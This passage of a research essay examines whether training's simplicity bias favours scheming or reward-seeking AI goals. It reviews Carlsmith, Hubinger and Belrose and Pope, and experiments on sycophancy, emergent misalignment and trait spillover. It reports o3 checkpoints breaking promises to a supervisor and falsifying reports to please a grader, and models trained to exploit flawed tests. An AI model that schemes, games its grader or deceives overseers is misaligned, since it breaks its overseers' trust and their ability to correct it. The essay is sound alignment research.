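How much 50 bits matters therefore depends on how training favours simplicity. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 bits is far too few to matter. If training works like a draw from a distribution in which each extra bit halves a goal's probability, 50 bits would be decisive. Mingard and colleagues found a bias of roughly that strength in small random networks, but they measured it over whole functions of seven binary inputs. No one has measured β for the goals of a large model, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

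Hubinger also uses bits, describing developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning how much extra selection they would need to get the intended model instead of a schemer. Ten bits might be manageable with modest changes to training, whereas 10,000 might require rebuilding it. In 2022 he said the number was unknown. The conditional measure gives a reason to expect a number closer to ten than to 10,000, at least for goals that match a concept the model already has.

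### Simplicity against speed

Schemers also have a disadvantage, because they have to do extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out from its own goal that it should do well in training, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to stop. Carlsmith compares this extra computation with the benefit of a simpler goal. He imagines a network that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and supposes that the reasoning takes at least ten of them, or 0.1% of its computation. By the earlier estimate, a concept such as honesty takes up a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of computation is a thousand times as large, and the gap would be far wider with the 50-bit figure.

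Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy, and the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because nobody knows how much a parameter matters in training relative to a step of computation. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it each time. In an ordinary network every input passes through the same number of layers, so slow reasoning is a disadvantage only if it takes capacity away from the task. He guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but that training may not select precisely enough for either to have much effect.

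The reasoning could also add to a schemer's length. Hubinger's sum leaves this out by giving every model the same optimization procedure. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that these discussions usually cover the simplicity of the goal alone, rather than that of all the weights that produce the behaviour. If the reasoning needed even 1,000 extra parameters, that would be 20 times the largest saving in Carlsmith's bound.

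Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doesn't expect this to help much against scheming. His evidence is double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as models grow, rises around the size where they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Among the translation models he discusses, the smallest that fit the training data had the worst test error. He infers that selecting for the least computation gives models that generalize badly, so developers who want capable models will move away from it. But shrinking a model reduces both its computation and the length of its parameter list, so we can't tell from these results which of the two hurts generalization.

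In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), Hubinger extends this argument to network size. A larger network can run algorithms that need more computation, so more algorithms are available to training, and the simplest one that fits is likely to be simpler than in a smaller network. On this view, size weakens the preference for fast algorithms relative to the preference for short ones.

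Suppose one algorithm takes 200 bits to state and runs in 10 steps, while another takes 50 bits and runs in 1,000 steps. A small network may be able to run only the fast one, while a large network can run either, so a bias toward simplicity would favor the shorter one. Larger networks can therefore arrive at simpler solutions even if the strength of the bias, β, is the same at every size. Line 1 of the original argument does not allow for this.

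Hubinger's second reason for thinking that larger networks favour simplicity more is that they generalize better, and if Occam's razor is true, a learner generalizes well to the extent that it favours simplicity. This reason is much weaker than the first, because larger networks could instead generalize better by learning better features or retaining more from rare examples. In the random networks that Teney and colleagues tested, width had no effect on complexity.

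Even if Hubinger is right about size, it isn't clear that larger models would be more likely to scheme. A larger network has more room for a schemer's extra reasoning, so the need for that reasoning no longer counts against scheming. But it probably also has better concepts of honesty and of what its developers want, which reduces the benefit of a simpler goal. Hubinger cites one experiment in which further training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Another commenter objected that researchers had deliberately put the deception there, so the result is weak evidence about deception that might arise by itself.

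### Counting goals

Some forecasts of scheming rely on how many goals lead to it, not on how simple those goals are. A great many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, and only a few goals lead to good behaviour without scheming. If training picks among them more or less at random, it will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reject this counting argument by applying it to a case where the answer is known. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get most other sums wrong. If the argument were sound, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but such networks do generalize.

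Neural networks can also reach solutions that generalize badly, so the difficulty of reaching such solutions doesn't explain why networks generalize. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to fit their training data but fail on other images. These classifiers scored close to chance on test images, yet their parameters were often close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%.

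Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the idea that you should assign equal probability to possibilities when you have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If you divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of 50%.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The addition example counts functions rather than parameter settings, and simple functions correspond to far more parameter settings than complex ones do. Hubinger agrees that counting functions leads to the false prediction that models will overfit. In his reply, he instead counts programs, giving equal weight to every possible continuation of a program's code. A program that needs n bits then has a total weight of 2^(−n), because the bits after the first n can take any value.

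Suppose that, given the world model, the intended goal takes 20 bits. Making a goal long-term takes 10 bits, and choosing a particular long-term goal takes 15 more. Each schemer's goal takes 25 bits, so it is only 1/32 as likely as the intended goal. But there are 2^15 (32,768) such goals, so together they are 1,024 times as likely. For Hubinger's argument to work, the 10 bits that all schemers share must be fewer than the 20 for the intended goal, but no particular schemer has to be simpler than the intended model.

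The result also depends on the strength of the bias. If each bit reduces a goal's weight by a factor of 2^β, then

odds of some schemer over the intended goal = 2^15 × 2^(−25β) ÷ 2^(−20β) = 2^(15 − 5β).

The odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of scheming when β is 1, even when β is 3, and in favour of the intended goal when β is higher. In this example, a stronger simplicity bias makes scheming less likely because the number of goals matters less and the length of each one matters more. If the shortest schemer's goal were shorter than the intended one, a stronger bias would make scheming more likely. So even if larger models favour simplicity more strongly, we can't predict how that affects scheming without comparing the lengths of the goals.

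Belrose replied that this weighting strongly favours short programs, so it is not indifference, and that there is no reason to expect results about idealized computers to hold for neural networks. Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings directly, but that nobody understands them well enough. Another commenter noted that goals on the intended side need to be counted too, since many goals might track reward closely without being long-term. Such goals can be reasonably safe without being exactly what the developers intended.

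Carlsmith's reply defends a weaker form of counting. If you know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to think he probably went to a Chinese one. This still seems reasonable if you have just learned that he passed over another city's many cinemas to play golf, but evidence about his taste in food could quickly change your mind. Similarly, someone who knows little about what training favours can start from counting, but should let any real evidence override it. This use of counting is sensible, but it can't support much confidence in either direction.

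Belrose and Pope also criticize arguments from simplicity. They say that if simplicity means a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, it is just another word for likelihood. Carlsmith makes the same complaint. Belrose and Pope add that a network could be very simple outside its training data, for example by always giving the same answer, yet networks don't learn this. Carlsmith answers that a rule that fits the training data and then switches to a constant is not simple, because it has to describe where the switch happens, which takes extra bits.

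Another of their objections is that networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually with the input, whereas a schemer would change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. This objection has some force, but it is about change in the raw input. A cue of only a few words, such as a sign that nobody is watching, might produce one of the largest differences in a capable model's features. A function can therefore change abruptly with the text but still change gradually with those features.

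Their most basic objection is to the idea of a separate goal. They expect networks to learn many context-dependent habits, which people may or may not describe as pursuing a goal. If so, Hubinger's sum has no goal term to compare. Carlsmith grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis for such a model, but notes that people act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. If training produces models that plan as people do, those models have goals that can be compared.

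Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. In 2022, Hubinger put it at about 90% for models trained without limit by reinforcement learning in complex environments, though he asked readers not to take his numbers too seriously. Neither estimate is based on measuring how simple the competing goals are for an actual model to represent.

### Other goals that become cheap

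Learned concepts shorten the description of the intended goal, but they also shorten the descriptions of competing goals. A model that understands honesty probably also understands graders, tests and reward. "Do what the developers intended" and "do what the grader rewards" may then take about the same number of bits to describe, just as positions 12,634 and 35,364 on Carlsmith's list differed by only 2 bits. Shortcuts pose the same problem, since pretraining can shorten their descriptions too.

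Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons to expect models that seek reward or something close to it. Such a model has a single goal that applies in every situation, and it doesn't need a schemer's extra reasoning. A schemer's instructions for when to stop seeking reward would never affect its behaviour in training, so they might gradually disappear, leaving a model that just seeks reward. Simplicity could therefore count against scheming without favouring the intended goal.

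Comparing the intended goal with the goal of getting reward also differs from comparing it with scheming, because reward is often flawed. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests, and some of the tests are wrong. A model that wants to pass tests will earn more reward on those tests than one that wants to write correct code. Wanting to pass tests therefore fits the training data better, so the learner's preference for simplicity is no longer the only factor in which goal it adopts.

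The two-part total gives a rough idea of how quickly reward could outweigh simplicity. If the grader marks the intended goal's answers wrong on 1% of tasks, that goal needs about 0.08 extra bits per task. It would lose a 2-bit advantage in length after about 25 tasks, and a 50-bit advantage after about 620. This treats rewards as labels, and no one has shown that reinforcement learning follows the formula. But large models train on far more than 620 tasks, so where goals differ by only a few dozen bits, even rare grading errors could matter more than simplicity.

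A model can't learn from rewards it never receives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many current models probably finish training without learning some tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. The essay also says a model could have a patchwork of motives that together earn full reward, rather than a general goal. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each might be enough.

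### When training history decides

If training selected very strongly for simple goals and its history didn't matter, it could give models goals unrelated to their training tasks. Carlsmith imagines that "maximize hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed world model. Training should then produce schemers with that goal, even if every task was about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe, and most stories about scheming involve goals related to the training tasks.

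Frequent use in training could plausibly make a concept easier to turn into a goal, much as the linear learner described earlier relied more on whichever feature had the larger scale. But the concepts that come up most often in training include the developers' instructions and the reward, so this effect would favor goals based on those concepts at least as much as a schemer's goals.

The order of learning may matter too. Hubinger considers high path dependence, in which two runs of the same training can produce very different models. As evidence, he notes that copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently. Under high path dependence, the outcome depends on which goals the model has when it begins to understand its own training. A model with rough stand-ins for the intended goal could change them into a pointer to what its developers want, or extend them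 into long-term goals and start to scheme. Hubinger thinks the second change is smaller, while Kirk thinks the first could be just as easy.

Two toy models of reinforcement learning show how early exploration and reward can each override a model's initial preference. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine the solution it learns. In *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very improbable and still dominate by the end if the training environments are diverse enough. The less probable it is at the start, the more diverse the environments must be.

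## Experiments on which learned concepts training turns into behaviour

If Carlsmith is right that a model needs very little extra information to turn a concept it already has into a goal, then several goals may require about the same amount. Experiments can help show which of these goals training produces, as moving the gold coin would for the game-playing agent.

### Learning from a flawed supervisor

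When a supervisor makes mistakes, "give the right answer" and "give the answer this supervisor would approve" become different rules. The second fits the feedback better because it also fits the mistakes, so training would favour the first only if it were simpler by enough to make up for its worse fit.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The strong student avoided some of its teacher's errors without seeing the true answers. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues conjecture that simplicity bias partly explains this. A pretrained student already has the relevant concepts, so the intended rule may be a simpler way for it to fit the labels than a rule that reproduces the teacher's misunderstandings.

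The two-part total shows when this should work. Suppose a teacher mislabels 10% of 10,000 items. A student that follows the intended rule needs about 0.47 bits per item to correct for the errors, or 4,700 bits in all. If the errors have no pattern, a rule that reproduces them has to list them, which takes about as many bits as it saves. If the teacher instead errs exactly when a user states a mistaken opinion, adding "agree with the user" to the rule might take 20 bits and would save that many after about 43 items. Harris and colleagues make the same distinction without the arithmetic, and expect models to copy systematic errors, such as a preference for flattery, because a simple rule can account for many of them.

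Burns and colleagues also gave the student unsupervised training related to the task before it saw the teacher's labels. According to Harris and colleagues, this reliably helped the student recover the true answers. The experiment comes close to the test of extractability that Lovering and colleagues proposed. But better answers do not show how many bits the extra training saved, and the training may also have made the student better at the task in general.

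To deal with systematic errors, Harris and colleagues propose describing the evaluator, including its faults, in each training prompt. In deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model already has a concept of a good evaluator and will act on it.

The first experiment fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, and a label in each prompt named the slant. The model was then tested with the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training. An automated grader rated 64.8% of its answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label result shows that extra words in the prompt were not enough to produce the improvement. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 82.0%, so accurate labels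 recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted data. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training texts, which may have influenced the scores.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether it was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The model also saw a label showing how easily agreement would sway the evaluator. At test time the label was 0%, lower than any in training.

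| Model | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Whenever s was below 1, honesty received a higher reward than agreement, so the training data already favoured honesty under the stricter labels. The model only had to extend that pattern to an even stricter evaluator, which is easier than working out for itself what an ideal evaluator would want.

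The averages also combine two different outcomes. Six of the nine training runs learned to respond strongly to the label, while the other three stayed as sycophantic as the original model. All nine started from the same pretrained model, so the rules' complexity relative to its features was the same in every run and can't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. Chance differences in what a model tried early in training might explain it. Harris and colleagues give simplicity as a motivation for their method, but their experiments test the method without measuring the length of any rule.

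### The grader or the developer

A model might also learn a general rule of doing whatever its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its answers in training. It might instead learn to do what users or developers want. The two rules produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the rules by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python and users preferred explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the compact style. They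 measured the difference as

gap = logit(rate when the grader favours the style) − logit(rate when the other party favours it),

where logit(r) = ln(r / (1 − r)). A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test and act accordingly.

Reversing the preferences helps control for simplicity. If the compact style were simpler for the model, both copies would lean towards it, and the lean would largely cancel in the gap. The gap therefore mostly reflects a difference in how the model treats the grader and the other party.

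To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which already favoured the grader before this training.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to train capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was uneven, and on two of the four main evaluations it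 was small or uncertain for some pairs.

Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
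|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents. The striking change is therefore the fall to 9% with documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

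All the checkpoints came from one run, so model size can't explain the trend. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for the change. The most natural reading is that reinforcement learning strengthened the connection between the model's existing concept of the grader's preferences and its actions. That could happen because "do what the grader rewards" is a short rule for the model, or because following it had earned more reward. The researchers did not measure the complexity of either rule.

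Their results for models that cheat on tests support the second possibility. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit flawed tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred list style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised the shift in Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15 points. Following the grader earns more reward when tests are flawed, so reward could explain the shift even if following the grader isn't the simpler rule.

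Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 and Olmo runs differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered.

### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

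To explain such differences, researchers need an account of why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common than others. A trait here is anything one can score in a model's answers, such as agreement with the user. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that change how common a trait is. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take up the same question and arrive at an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, it is

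change in the trait's average = covariance of ω and s,

where s is an answer's score on the trait and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A trait spreads if the answers that become more likely tend to have it, whatever the reason they became more likely.

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. A training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. The share of answers that agree with the user then becomes

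0.5 × (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.52.

Agreement has risen by 2 points, although the reward depended only on correctness.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with another person's suggestion as a hint, and earned reward only for correct answers. The competing rules were to do the arithmetic and to follow the hint. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The equation closely matched the measured changes.

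When the hints were right half the time, following them fit the feedback less well than doing the arithmetic correctly, and earned only half of the available reward. The small model still learned to follow them within 100 updates. Following a hint was probably much easier for it than getting the arithmetic right, but Soubki and colleagues did not separately measure how hard each rule was.

The equation also suggests why the variety of training tasks matters. Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. As a simplified example, suppose training lasts 2,000 steps and a strategy's weight doubles with every 100 steps in which it earns reward. A general strategy starts out 1,024 times less likely than a local tactic that works in only one environment.

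With a single environment, both strategies double 20 times, so the local tactic keeps its lead of 1,024 to 1. With ten environments, each environment has its own local tactic, which gets only 200 steps and doubles twice. The general strategy earns reward in every environment, so it still doubles 20 times and ends up ahead of each local tactic by 256 to 1. The example assumes that the general strategy's gains in one environment carry over fully to the others, which may not happen in real training.

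Description length can also favour general strategies, because one general rule can be shorter than many local ones. But neither variety in the environments nor description length by itself favours reward-seeking over other general strategies, such as "Do what the user asked", which also works across environments. *Physics of RL* distinguishes reasoning about reward from behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning, and the intended goal could fall into either category.

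The result also depends on how common a strategy is at the start. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played games in which a key usually worked, but evidence in the game could make a hammer the better choice. The models could learn to keep using the key or to switch when the evidence called for it. When 1 in 23 decisions in the pretraining examples was a switch, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were rarer, training strengthened the habit of using the key and left the models worse than before.

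In one run, a model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It must have carried the behaviour over from other cases. Training seems to have reinforced a shared concept, something like "switch when the evidence changes", though the result doesn't measure that concept's length.

### Similar weight changes from different harmful datasets

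Fine-tuning on narrow examples can also change behaviour far outside them. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved across many unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "behave harmfully in general". If a pretrained model already has a concept of a harmful character, the second rule may be shorter, since it needs no condition about when to apply. When the training tied insecure code to a trigger, the wider misbehaviour appeared only when the trigger was present.

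A 2025 paper, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, compared the weight changes that different harmful datasets produced. If u and v are two such changes, written as long lists of numbers, their cosine similarity is

(u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v).

The similarity between two changes is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The changes from different datasets had relatively high similarity and lay largely in the same few directions. Blending the weights of two fine-tuned models also produced models that were coherent and broadly misaligned.

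Two random directions in a space of a million parameters would typically have a similarity of about 0.001, so a high value is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that training on each dataset adjusted the same structure, already built in pretraining, rather than building a new one. But part of the similarity could come from fine-tuning itself. Hunter and colleagues found that models shift in characteristic ways regardless of which trait the training targets. The similarity between harmful datasets is therefore evidence of a shared harmful concept only to the extent that it exceeds the similarity between harmless datasets.

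The simplicity account depends on how much information is needed to get from the pretrained model to the general rule, compared with how much is needed to get to the narrow one. Even a perfect similarity between two changes would not measure this. Two identical changes made up of a million arbitrary numbers have a similarity of 1, but either takes millions of bits to describe. Similarity can also be 0 when both changes have very short descriptions, as when each alters a different single weight. High similarity shows only that someone who already has one change needs little extra information to describe the other.

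### What a forecaster can predict before training

The Price equation can't forecast a training run by itself, because ω depends on the model's probabilities after each step. But a forecaster could sample answers from the untrained model, score them for reward and the trait, and check whether the two correlate. If they do, the trait will probably spread at first. If a behaviour never appears in the samples, training can't begin by reinforcing it directly, although it may still emerge through generalization from another behaviour, as it did in the game with the hammer. The forecast becomes less reliable as training continues, because the correlation between reward and the trait can change.

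Hunter and colleagues tested forecasts more directly. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, risk-taking and power-seeking, and measured how training on each trait changed the other 23. The table shows how well several kinds of forecast matched the ranking of these side effects, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Basis for the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
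| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, best versions | About 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The side effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

Trial runs on other models therefore gave much better forecasts than theory did. When models predicted their own changes, they chose correctly between up, down and no change 60% of the time. Some side effects would have been hard to guess. Training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, which is the opposite of what human psychology would lead us to expect. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so individual effects like this one are less certain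 than the overall correlations.

In the third row, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning targeted the same traits from the same starting model, so each trait had the same complexity relative to that model's features. The side effects still differed considerably. Forecasting them would therefore require knowing the training method as well as how simple each trait is for the model.

Before the results came out, the same group invited outsiders to submit theories of how the side effects work. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports that the best outside entry scored 0.36, where the highest possible score was about 0.85. If its blank cells count as predictions of no change, that entry scored 0.28, and the forecast from human psychology came first with 0.30. These forecasts do better than chance, but they are too weak to predict with confidence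 which side effects a particular training run will have. None of the forecasts in the table used the number of bits it takes to express a trait in a model's features, so we don't yet know whether that measurement would do better.
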